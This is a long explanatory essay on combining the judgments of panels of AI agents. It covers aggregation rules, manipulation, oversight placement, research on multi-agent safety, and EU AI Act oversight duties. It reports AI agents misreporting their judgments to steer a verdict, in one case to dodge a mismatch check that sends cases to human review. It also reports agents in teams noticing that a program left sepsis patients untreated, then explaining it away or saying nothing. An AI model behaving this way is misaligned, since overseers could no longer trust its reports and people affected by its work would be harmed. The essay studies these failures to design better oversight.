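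An agent's judgments on the two premises may also depend on each other. List considers the extreme case in which each member is either right about both premises or wrong about both. No dilemma can then occur, so the procedures always agree. If each member is right 70% of the time and both premises hold, a panel of three approves the change 78.4% of the time under either procedure.

Something similar happens if agents decide on a verdict first and then write reasons to fit. An agent that favors a change may answer yes to both premises, and one that opposes it may answer no to both. No agent then accepts just one premise, so the two procedures give the same answer, but the votes on the premises add no information to the votes on the verdict.

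Weaker connections seem to matter less. Hartmann and colleagues modelled a group of seven in which the truth of one premise made the other more or less likely, and found that this changed the comparison only modestly. When members were right 60% of the time, giving the conclusion about as much weight as each premise was slightly better. When they were right two thirds of the time, giving the conclusion less weight was better.

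### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have measured how often panels of language models produce a discursive dilemma, or which procedure is right when they do. The closest study, *Reasoning Jury* (2026), tests panels of models that judge written reasoning, and compares majority voting with accepting every finding that at least one juror reports. On four mixed panels, majority voting found 38% to 63% of what it should have found, although its findings were the most reliable. This result is consistent with jurors often noticing different things, but the study does not test whether a panel's reasons contradict its verdict.

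A direct experiment would need cases in which the truth of each premise is known separately. Researchers could start with software changes that work, then remove tests from some, introduce a data fault into others, and do both to a third group. Several models would judge the premises p and q and the conclusion r for each change. The same models would also judge only one of the three in separate conversations, to show whether stating a verdict changes how they judge the premises. Some models may accept both premises and still reject r, and the researchers would have to count these inconsistent reports rather than discard them.

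The researchers could then run both procedures, a distance-based rule and a deciding agent on the same reports. They would record wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately, check whether each verdict rested on the right reasons, and measure correlations between members and between premises. Because the mix of faults would be artificial, they would also have to reweight the results to match how often each fault occurs in practice.

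Voting on the premises is right more often overall if the change is actually safe in more than half of dilemmas, and voting on the verdict is right more often if it is safe in fewer than half. Estimating that share to within five percentage points takes about 400 dilemmas. To produce that many, a three-member panel would have to review about 5,800 changes if dilemmas arise in 6.6% of them, or about 11,000 if they arise in 3.5%.

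## Who can steer the final answer

The accuracy comparisons above assume that every agent reports what it believes and that nobody chooses the questions to get a particular result. In practice, an agent may misreport its judgments or argue persuasively for a wrong answer, and whoever writes the questions may choose them to favor a result. The table shows how each party could influence the answer in the release review, where A accepts both premises, B rejects q and C rejects p.

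| Position | One member | The aggregator | Whoever sets the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the final answers | B or C can turn "block" into "approve" by switching its vote on r | Nothing, if it only counts | Can get "approve" by asking about p and q instead |
| Settle the reasons first | B or C can turn "approve" into "block" by denying a premise it accepts | Nothing, if it only counts | Can get "block" by asking about r before one of the premises |
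| Let one agent decide | Can try to persuade the deciding agent | Can choose any verdict | Writes the instructions and decides what the members examine |
| Pass the disagreement on | Can keep a question open by dissenting, if the rule is unanimity | Nothing, because a person decides | Sets the quota and what happens while a case is open |

A fixed rule takes discretion away from the aggregator, but not from the members or from whoever sets the questions.

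### Persuading a deciding agent

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far members of a group can sway the agent that decides. The deciding agent read a multiple-choice question and reports from five peers, then gave its own answer. Each report contained an answer and a one-sentence reason. Some peers had instructions to argue for the same wrong option, and the rest tried to answer correctly.

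The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on two sets of questions. One set covers science and mathematics, with ten options per question. The other covers race, and the text of each question contains the answer, but a stereotype may suggest a different one. In the first three columns, all the agents ran on the same model. In the last column, o4-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, read reports from GPT-4o.

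| Misleading peers out of five | GPT-4o, science | Claude 3.5 Haiku, science | GPT-4o, race | o4-mini, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 58.7% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 57.7% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 54.3% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 36.2% | 79.2% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 23.3% | 59.7% | 82.6% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 15.2% | 51.6% | 71.7% |

One or two misleading peers did little harm, but accuracy fell sharply once they were the majority. GPT-4o answered 46.8% of the science questions correctly without any peers, and did worse than that with three misleading reports. Reasoning helped o4-mini only where the text settled the answer. On other questions about race, where the correct answer was that nobody could tell, its accuracy fell from 99% with no misleading peers to 67% with three and 28% with five.

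Still, a vote among the five peers would have done worse. It would have scored 0% in the last three rows, because three votes for the same wrong option always win. The deciding agents kept some of their own judgment, even though they were told to answer based on the other agents' responses. Those instructions probably explain some of the conformity, and a pipeline that asks its deciding agent to check each claim might get different results.

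Counting votes has the advantage of ignoring how members argue, whereas Ko and colleagues found that a deciding agent is influenced by it. When Qwen2.5-7B decided and three peers were misleading, its accuracy on general knowledge questions was 29.9% if the peers ran on the same model, 22.6% if they ran on the larger Qwen2.5-14B, and 25.2% if they ran on GPT-4o, which is stronger than either. They suggest that arguments from a related model are more persuasive, although on the social bias questions GPT-4o misled Qwen2.5-7B slightly more than Qwen2.5-14B did.

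A single misleading peer also had more influence when it wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. The longer reports lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by about ten percentage points on bias questions where the text gave the answer. They contained more arguments as well as more words, so either could explain the drop. Appeals to expertise, logic or emotion had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter model but lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to seven points on bias questions without a clear answer. These appeals made no difference to the larger model when the text gave the answer.

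The models in these experiments date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones may resist better. But *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight orchestrators, including the 2026 models GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and found that the identity shown for an agent affected which agent's response the orchestrator obtained and acted on, even when the agent's underlying model stayed the same.

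### Misreporting to a fixed rule

Members can influence the result of a fixed rule without persuading anyone. In the release review, the premise-based procedure approves a change that B considers unsafe. But if B misreports its judgment and votes that the tests are inadequate, p loses two votes to one and the procedure blocks the change.

B gets the verdict it wanted, but the group now officially holds that the tests are inadequate and the data compatible, and B disagrees with both findings. Engineers who rely on this record will work on the tests and leave the data format alone.

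Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, worked out which rules prevent this. They call a rule manipulable if a member who disagrees with the group about some statement φ can bring the group round to its own view of φ by submitting a different report. In symbols, member i's honest report Jᵢ disagrees about φ with

F(J₁, …, Jᵢ, …, Jₙ)

but agrees about φ with

F(J₁, …, Jᵢ*, …, Jₙ)

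for some other report Jᵢ*. They proved that a rule with universal domain resists manipulation exactly when it meets two conditions from the earlier theorems, independence and monotonicity.

For one half of the proof, suppose the verdict on φ depends only on the votes on φ, and switching a vote toward one side never moves the verdict to the other. A member can then do no more for its view on φ than vote honestly. For the other half, suppose the rule is not independent. Then some member can flip the verdict on φ by changing only its answers to other questions. One of its two reports produces a verdict that contradicts its view on φ. If that report is the honest one, the member does better by submitting the other.

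| Rule | Resists misreporting? | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on r only | Yes | No verdict on p or q |
| Premise-based procedure | Only for the verdicts on p and q | Members can distort premises to change r |
| Veto rule | Yes | A single "no" defeats a statement |
| The same high quota for every statement | Yes | Some questions may stay open |
| Closest consistent set of answers | No | Answers to one question affect another |
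| Fixed member decides | Yes | Nobody else has any influence |

A second theorem, by Dietrich and List, applies when the agents also vote on the definition of r. If the group must always give complete and consistent answers, and each statement can be accepted or rejected depending on the reports, only a dictatorship resists misreporting. The theorem does not apply to the veto rule in the release review because the team fixed the definition beforehand.

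Whether B would use its opportunity depends on its goal. Dietrich and List call members outcome-oriented if they care only about the conclusion, and reason-oriented if they care only about the premises. A reason-oriented B has nothing to gain from denying p, since B would then consider the group wrong about p. An outcome-oriented B can safely deny both premises without knowing how the others will vote, because a "no" on a premise never makes approval more likely.

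If all members are outcome-oriented, A accepts both premises while B and C deny both, so the premise-based procedure blocks the change, as a direct vote on r would. Dietrich and List prove that when all members are outcome-oriented, the two procedures always have equilibria with the same verdict. Large panels then lose the extra accuracy that voting on premises can bring, and they record false reasons for their verdicts. Language models might behave this way if their training rewards them for the final verdict, but this needs to be tested.

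Even a rule that resists misreporting only protects against members who want the group to share their own judgments. Dietrich and List mention an oil company owner who believes that carbon emissions warm the planet but wants a group to deny it to avoid higher taxes. An agent with a similar aim can vote falsely on r directly. It needs others to vote the same way under a majority rule, but it can block every release alone under the veto rule.

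Manipulation can be easy to calculate in particular cases, although some theorists have hoped it would be too hard. In *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) proved that deciding whether a member can gain by misreporting under the premise-based procedure is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They warn against relying on this result for protection because it concerns the worst cases. In the release review, for example, B can see at once which answer to change.

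### Extreme scores

One agent can move an average more easily than a vote. Suppose three agents rate the risk of a change from 0 to 10, and their honest ratings are 7, 8 and 4. The average is 6.3 and the median is 7. If the third agent reports 0 instead of 4, whether through a fault or to make the change look safer, the average drops to 5 but the median stays at 7.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, applied this idea to panels of models that score responses on four or five qualities at once, such as correctness and clarity. Their method replaces the average with the geometric median, the point y that minimises the total distance to the judges' scores y₁ to yₙ:

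Σ ‖y − yᵢ‖, summed over all n judges.

With only one quality, this is the ordinary median. With any number of qualities, judges who make up less than half of the panel can move it only a limited distance from the other judges' scores, however extreme their own scores are. If scores have no limits, a single judge can move an average any distance. Adding more judges makes the shift from a given score smaller, but a more extreme score can still produce a shift of any size.

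Judges also produce extreme scores by accident. When software could not read a judge's output, it recorded zero for every quality. This happened to 3.4% of scores on one test set and 0.6% on another, but to up to 33% of the smallest judge's scores on prompts in several languages.

Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 judge models with 4 to 675 billion parameters and deliberately corrupted some of the scores. When the corruption affected several qualities together, the geometric median did about 19% better than the average for the same amount of computation. Its lead was far larger, by factors of up to about a thousand, when the false scores could lie far outside the scale. A pipeline could avoid much of that damage by rejecting scores outside the scale. When the judges' errors were small, random and unbiased, plain averaging worked better.

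The protection also fails if half of the judges give bad scores at the same time. Acharya and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 between the judges' bad scores, so this will happen more often than with independent judges.

Another drawback of robust averages is that they discount an outlying rating whether the agent that gave it is faulty or is the only one that found the problem. If one agent rates the risk of data loss at 10 because it ran a test, and two others rate it at 0 because they saw nothing wrong, the median is 0.

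The geometric median does somewhat better if each agent finds a different fault. Suppose three agents rate three risks, and each gives a 10 to a different risk and 0 to the other two. Taking the median separately for each risk gives 0 for all three, so every warning disappears. The geometric median gives 3.3 for each risk, which at least shows that something is wrong.

### How a synthesising agent affects a discussion

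The deciding agent can influence the result even when every report is accurate, because it chooses how to interpret the reports. An agent with high selector quality usually chooses well, but its choice may still depend on details that should not matter.

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) examined how such details affect a committee. For 20 rounds, five agents discussed a policy question with three options. In each round, every agent read up to 15 earlier arguments, wrote its own and divided its support among the options. The study used 12 questions, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance.

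To measure instability, the researchers ran the same committee R times. Let sᵢ(t) be the agents' average support for the three options in run i after round t. The average distance between runs is

D(t) = 2 / (R(R − 1)) × Σ ‖sᵢ(t) − sⱼ(t)‖, summed over all pairs of runs i < j.

For example, if support is split 50%, 30% and 20% in one run and 40%, 40% and 20% in another, the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of D(t) over rounds 3 to 20. Its slope, λ, is positive if the runs drift apart, and D(t) grows by a factor of about e^λ per round.

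In the first experiment, the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B with all randomness removed, so the same text always produced the same discussion. The researchers made 20 versions of each question that differed only in wording or layout, and checked by hand that the facts and options were unchanged. The discussions diverged on nearly every question, and the final decision often changed. When the agents judged the question once, without discussion, their decision was often less sensitive to the wording.

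The second experiment used commercial models and repeated identical text, with the temperature (the setting for randomness in word choice) at zero. The table gives the results for one of the health questions.

| Committee | λ | Implied growth in distance, rounds 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of GPT-4.1-mini, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| Five copies of GPT-4.1-mini, with roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
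| Five different models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Five different models, with roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Mixing models made this discussion less predictable, although it can make a vote more accurate. Assigning roles increased instability among identical models but reduced it among different ones.

One of the roles was a Chair, whose job was to synthesise the discussion. On this health question, removing the Chair's role reduced λ more than removing any other role. Removing the others had almost no effect or increased λ slightly. Removing the Chair's role also reduced λ on the four other questions tested, though the evidence was clear only for immigration and weaker for climate, speech and AI governance.

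The likely reason is that the other agents respond to the Chair's synthesis, so a small change in its wording can affect everything that follows. In line with this, letting the agents see only three earlier arguments instead of 15 reduced λ on all four questions where Shimao and colleagues tried it. The finding therefore applies most directly to orchestrators and moderators that send summaries back to the members. A deciding agent that writes one answer at the end has no such feedback, though it may still be sensitive to wording.

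The experiments show that one sensible-looking transcript is poor evidence of what a committee would decide if someone phrased the question slightly differently. They don't establish that the Chair pushed committees towards a particular option, or that stable committees made better decisions, since the policy questions had no correct answers.

### Choosing the questions and their order

Whoever writes the questions can also change the result by asking different ones. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank whose chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. So the chair replaces that question with two others and has the board vote on those.

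| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise? (removed) | yes | no | no | no |
| Will the economy grow? (added) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| If it grows, will prices rise? (added) | yes | yes | no | yes |

The board's two new judgments imply that prices will rise. Nobody has changed their mind or voted dishonestly, so nothing in the record looks suspicious. The release team can choose its outcome in the same way, since asking about r blocks the change and asking about p and q approves it.

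Dietrich asks which rules would leave a chair without this power, and identifies two important conditions. The first is independence, which means the group decides each question separately. Otherwise, adding or removing other questions can reverse the verdict. The second is that the group must accept whatever its members all agree on, including statements that nobody put to a vote.

The veto rule meets the first condition but not the second. In the release review, it rejects both premises because each has one opponent. If someone added the question "Is at least one of the two premises true?", all three agents would say yes, and the group would contradict itself.

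Dietrich shows that respecting every such agreement amounts to always adopting one member's complete report, as selection does, though not necessarily the same member's each time. But he also proves that only a dictatorship can meet both conditions, except when there are at most two questions or when the questions form a scale, so that each "yes" implies the next. Unlike p, q and r, the questions "Is the fault critical?", "Is it at least serious?" and "Is it at least minor?" form a scale, and majority voting on them is safe with an odd number of members.

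Whoever sets the order of the questions has a similar power if earlier answers bind later ones. In the section on the theorem, three different orders led to the reports of A, B and C respectively. According to List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, members may have a reason to give false answers even when the order is fixed, if a different order would have changed the outcome. B is in this situation when it denies p.

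List's model also applies to a single agent. If the agent's first impressions of p, q and r contradict each other and it settles the questions one by one, the order can determine its conclusion. A deciding agent that works through a checklist may therefore be influenced by the order of the questions, just as a group can be.

Barberà and Gerber (2017), who study votes on a series of alternatives, note that control over the order is very influential but not absolute. In the release review, the order of p, q and r matters only when the majority's answers contradict each other, which may be rare.

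An orchestrator has wider control because it chooses the questions when it splits a task among specialists. It often also combines their reports into the final answer. It may do this badly without trying to steer the result. If the way it splits the task depends on how the request is worded, a small rewording could change which faults the specialists look for.

Suppose an orchestrator divides the release review into tests, security and code style. No agent checks whether the change is compatible with existing data, so B's objection never arises. Every specialist can report honestly and approve its own part. Neither a vote nor a premise-based procedure that uses the three reports as premises can recover the missing judgment. Passing on disagreement doesn't help either, because the specialists have nothing to disagree about. A deciding agent might notice the gap, but if it is also the orchestrator,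 it has already overlooked it once.

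## Where oversight should sit

The errors a reviewer can catch depend on where in the pipeline the review takes place. If an orchestrator never assigns a check of the data format, for example, a reviewer can notice the gap only by comparing the reports with the original request. Someone who reads one specialist's report, or only the final verdict, has little reason to suspect that the check is missing.

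The reviewer can be a person or a trusted automated system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes an oversight layer made up of a monitor that detects when someone should intervene and an interface for intervening. An automated reviewer helps if the monitor flags many actions.

A check can sit in three places:

| Place | What the reviewer sees | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
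|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' reports | One agent's answer, reasons and evidence | Misread files, badly run tests, unsupported claims | How the pipeline combines the reports | Grows with the number of agents |
| Aggregation step | All the reports beside the proposed answer | Dropped objections, overruled majorities, invented claims | Errors that all members share | One review per answer, but possibly a long one |
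| Finished answer | The verdict, or the product itself | Faults that show up in a test, whichever agent caused them | Dissent and evidence that the answer leaves out | Little for reading, sometimes a lot for testing |

Checking every report gives the reviewer the most detail. In the release review, an engineer could rerun B's test and find out whether the data are incompatible. But Moonshot's K2.6 system can use 300 sub-agents on one question, and at two minutes per report, an engineer would need ten hours to read their work.

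Reading the finished answer is much quicker, but "release with caveats" looks equally sensible whether the agents found a minor flaw or a serious one. Testing the finished product is more useful. By running the change on a copy of the stored data, the engineer may find a format error that all three agents missed. But many answers, such as a research report or a policy recommendation, have no comparable test.

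A team can also vary how much it checks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long sequences of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, with fewer approvals once agents have proved reliable. A release that the team can undo in a minute may need only an automatic test, but a person should review one that permanently rewrites customer records.

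### The argument for checking the aggregation step

A reviewer at the aggregation step can see all the reports and where they disagree. If one report raises an objection that the proposed answer leaves out, the reviewer can ask why. This review also takes place before anyone acts on the answer, and the pipeline needs only one per question.

Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, make a legal argument for placing oversight at a similar point. They want it to shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, because interactions between agents create new risks there. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* likewise makes whoever operates this layer responsible for keeping oversight coherent when agents delegate work or cross organisational boundaries. Besides aggregation, the layer also handles splitting the task and deciding which tools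 each agent may use.

The advantage depends on what the reviewer receives. If the agents have debated for several rounds, their latest messages may omit critical facts. If the reviewer receives only the synthesis, they can't tell from "block: incompatible data" whether C also reported inadequate tests. The reviewer needs the reports the agents wrote before any discussion, and the request that the orchestrator received.

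### How an orchestrator can fail

A fault in the aggregator can affect every answer the pipeline gives. In an analysis for Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues warn that orchestrators may split tasks inconsistently, choose unsuitable specialists, or perform worse in complex situations.

The institute's analysis also explains how a small error can spread when later agents accept it without question. In a hypothetical example, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders material for 105,000 units, a planning agent books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses. The later agents all do their jobs correctly, but the company has committed millions by the time managers notice the mistake.

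An aggregation check might catch this if it compared the forecast with past sales. It would probably miss the problem if it only tested whether the agents agreed, because the later three all relied on the same number. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case in which five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss a new type of fraud, and their agreement makes the system look confident. A reviewer running on the same model could easily miss the fraud too.

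Switching to a different aggregator replaces one weakness with another. Reid and colleagues note that a vote can withstand the failure of one agent but can follow a biased majority, while a judge model can weigh arguments in more detail but becomes a single point of failure. Feeding a synthesis back to the members, as the Chair did in the committee experiments, can make these problems worse.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds that people often mistake the orchestration layer for the whole set of safeguards. The layer can enforce only those requirements that software can check with the information available while the agents run. For example, it can block an unauthorized agent from deploying a change, but it may not be able to detect that the change will corrupt records next month. The paper therefore calls for separate evidence that the controls worked, from methods such as replaying past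 runs and deliberately introducing faults.

Reid and colleagues suggest such a test for the manufacturer, in which the team would plant the "105K" error in a simulation, measure how much money the later agents waste, and time how long a manager takes to trace it to the chart. A release team could plant a known data fault in the same way. If no agent reports it, the agents need better tools or instructions. If an agent reports it but the final answer omits it, the fault lies in the aggregation.

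According to Reid and colleagues, human reviewers generally give more trustworthy judgments but cost far more, while models can read large numbers of logs but may invent facts or be swayed by persuasive writing. Reid and colleagues recommend testing a model reviewer against a sample of human judgments before relying on it, and repeating the test whenever the tasks, the models or the links between agents change.

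### A mismatch check for the release review

Much of the aggregation check needs no model at all. For the release review, a few lines of code can compare the agents' judgments with the answer that the pipeline is about to issue:

1. Each agent answers yes or no to p, q and r and attaches its evidence, before it sees the other reports. The code stores these answers where the deciding agent cannot edit them.
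2. The code checks that each agent accepts r exactly when it accepts both p and q, and returns any report that breaks this rule.
3. It computes the premise-based result from the votes on p and q, and the conclusion-based result from the votes on r.
4. The deciding agent submits its verdict, along with its own judgments on p and q.
5. The code compares the verdict with both results. If all three match, the pipeline acts on the verdict. Otherwise, a person receives the reports and the evidence.

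| Premise-based result | Conclusion-based result | Answer issued | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | approve | approve | The release goes ahead |
| block | block | block | The release stops |
| approve | block | approve or block | A person decides, because the votes conflict |
| block | block | approve | A person decides, because the agent overruled both votes |
| approve | approve | block | A person decides, because the agent overruled both votes |
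| either | either | release with caveats | A person decides, because the answer was not an option |

The table omits one combination, in which the votes on the premises block a change but the vote on the verdict approves it. Consistent reports cannot produce this combination. The check on individual reports is still necessary, because vote totals can hide contradictory reports, as they did with agents D, E and F.

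With A, B and C, the two results conflict, so the case goes to a person whatever the deciding agent chooses. That person can read B's error message and run the test again.

A mismatch does not prove that the deciding agent is wrong. The agent may have overruled A and C on the data because only B ran a test, which is a good reason. The check still allows this, but someone has to confirm the decision.

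The code should compare reasons as well as verdicts. Suppose all three agents accept the tests, but two reject the data format. Both procedures block the release. If the deciding agent also blocks it but blames the tests, the verdicts match, yet the engineers fix the wrong thing. Comparing its judgments on the tests and the data format with the majority's would reveal the error.

A pipeline of specialists has no majorities to compare, but the code can flag any approval that goes ahead despite an objection.

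Unlike the abstention methods described earlier, the mismatch check requires neither stated probabilities nor past questions with known answers. Its main drawback is that it takes up a reviewer's time. If dilemmas occur at the 6.6% rate calculated earlier for three independent agents that are right 70% of the time, a team with 200 changes a day would send about 13 of them to a person, plus any in which the deciding agent overruled both votes.

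The check would still miss most wrong answers. If the deciding agent always follows the vote on r, then on the same assumptions it is wrong in 19.1% of cases. In 15.9% of all cases, both votes are wrong and the check doesn't flag the error, so it flags only about one in six errors. With the correlated errors of the earlier example, it flags about one in 13.

A team can look for these shared errors by having people review a random sample of the cases that passed. With the correlated agents, about ten of every 50 sampled cases would be wrong. The reviewers would need evidence the agents didn't use, such as a test on real data, or they might repeat the agents' mistakes.

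A member can also stop the check from sending a case to a person. If B misreports its judgment of the tests, as in the earlier example, both procedures block the release and the case is no longer sent for review. Even when agents are honest, the reasons they record may not be what produced their verdicts. The code also cannot compare answers to a question that the agents were never asked.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

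An agent may also notice a serious problem and do nothing because it considers the problem someone else's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams. They used five Claude models, and every agent in a team ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had records from 400 patients, and the researchers tested the program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. These goals conflict, because treating only the 27 sepsis patients needed to reach 95% brings the average cost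 to $1,445. The safety score was the share of sepsis patients that the program chose to treat.

In another task, the agents built a program that recommends 50 news articles. They had to keep misinformation to 5% of the list while attracting at least five million views. Meeting both targets was also impossible, because the most popular articles were mostly false. Here the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

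In each team, a project manager split the work into eight modules and assigned one to each of eight programmers, who could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The table shows the single agent's safety score minus the team's, in percentage points.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |
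| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest on news. A team therefore cannot predict how safely a group of agents will behave by testing one agent or by testing the group on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded, with supporting quotations, whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single Mythos Preview agents. Some agents that noticed the harm assigned the repair to someone else, explained the harm away, or said nothing.

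Across the five models, the single agent led by an average of 24.1 points on sepsis. The lead fell to 3.9 points when the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap, but does not prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. On the news task, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, a result that was not statistically significant.

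Several obvious remedies did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. On sepsis, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety was also not enough, nor was requiring them to report concerns to the manager. A group chat helped some models but not others.

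In the most reliable remedy, the manager appointed one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and free to edit any file. The manager also wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work, and shared it with everyone. The table shows the average change in safety score compared with the ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
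| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Each change alone had uneven effects. The lead made teams test and repair the sepsis program more often, while the specification seems to have made the agents more cautious without increasing testing. Even together, the two changes closed only part of the gap with Opus 4.6 on the news task.

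A third set of tasks asked for consulting proposals on ten topics, from managing factory waste to evading sanctions. A model scored the proposals on eight ethical criteria. Teams of 11 or 12 agents running on Opus 4.1 produced less ethical proposals than a single agent did. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's, and adding a specification as well worked best. Opus 4.7 also showed some gaps between teams and single agents, and the other models showed smaller ones.

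These experiments do not show that teams are less safe in general. They tested only Claude models, on tasks chosen partly because earlier work had found a gap. The two programming tasks also forced a choice between safety and another stated goal, so part of the result is that teams weighed the two goals differently. That does little to excuse the result in the sepsis task, where the team's savings came from discharging patients who would die.

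The results are a reason not to rely on checks of individual reports. Reviewers who approved one module at a time did little to make the assembled program safer, even when told to think about the whole. The safety lead may have done better because it was both required to test the complete program and authorized to change it.

In the release review, a safety lead could run the complete change on a copy of the stored data and block the change if the test fails. The team's advance definition of a safe release already serves partly as a specification. But a lead that can alter every part of the work gains considerable power over the result, so its decisions should go through the mismatch check too.

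### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and policing. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

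- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Operators of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 if the systems are on the market before the rules begin to apply.

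Article 14 does not mention multi-agent systems. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate legal category, but the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. It describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat several AI systems as one if they jointly and materially influence a decision about an individual. This includes agents that coordinate through linked actions for a high-risk purpose. A company could not avoid the rules by splitting the assessment of job applicants among five agents that each do something minor, or by adding a human approval step. Purely procedural or preparatory functions could remain exempt if they are genuinely separate and do not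 shape the decision.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary software releases, but it would generally cover a panel of agents that ranks job applicants. The Act would not specify where the employer should put the check, though. The European Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk, and that others will follow on how to meet the requirements. Still, a recruiter who sees only the combined answer would struggle to detect anomalies or interpret the output correctly, so access to the individual agents' reports would make compliance easier to defend.

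Legal scholars doubt that the required oversight is always possible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent may act faster than anyone can review, or present a confident account that encourages automation bias. The Act names this bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences. Showing reviewers the dissenting reports may reduce the bias by giving them a specific reason to look again.

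*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agent systems cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if their behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to start by listing every action their agents can take in the outside world. For a pipeline, that list would also show which actions depend on the combined answer and so need checking first.

Article 14 prescribes how to combine human judgments in one case. If a system identifies a person remotely, for example from a camera image, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. This is a veto rule with two human members, and it protects people best if the two do not make the same mistakes. They may do so if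 both start from the same AI match and blurred image.
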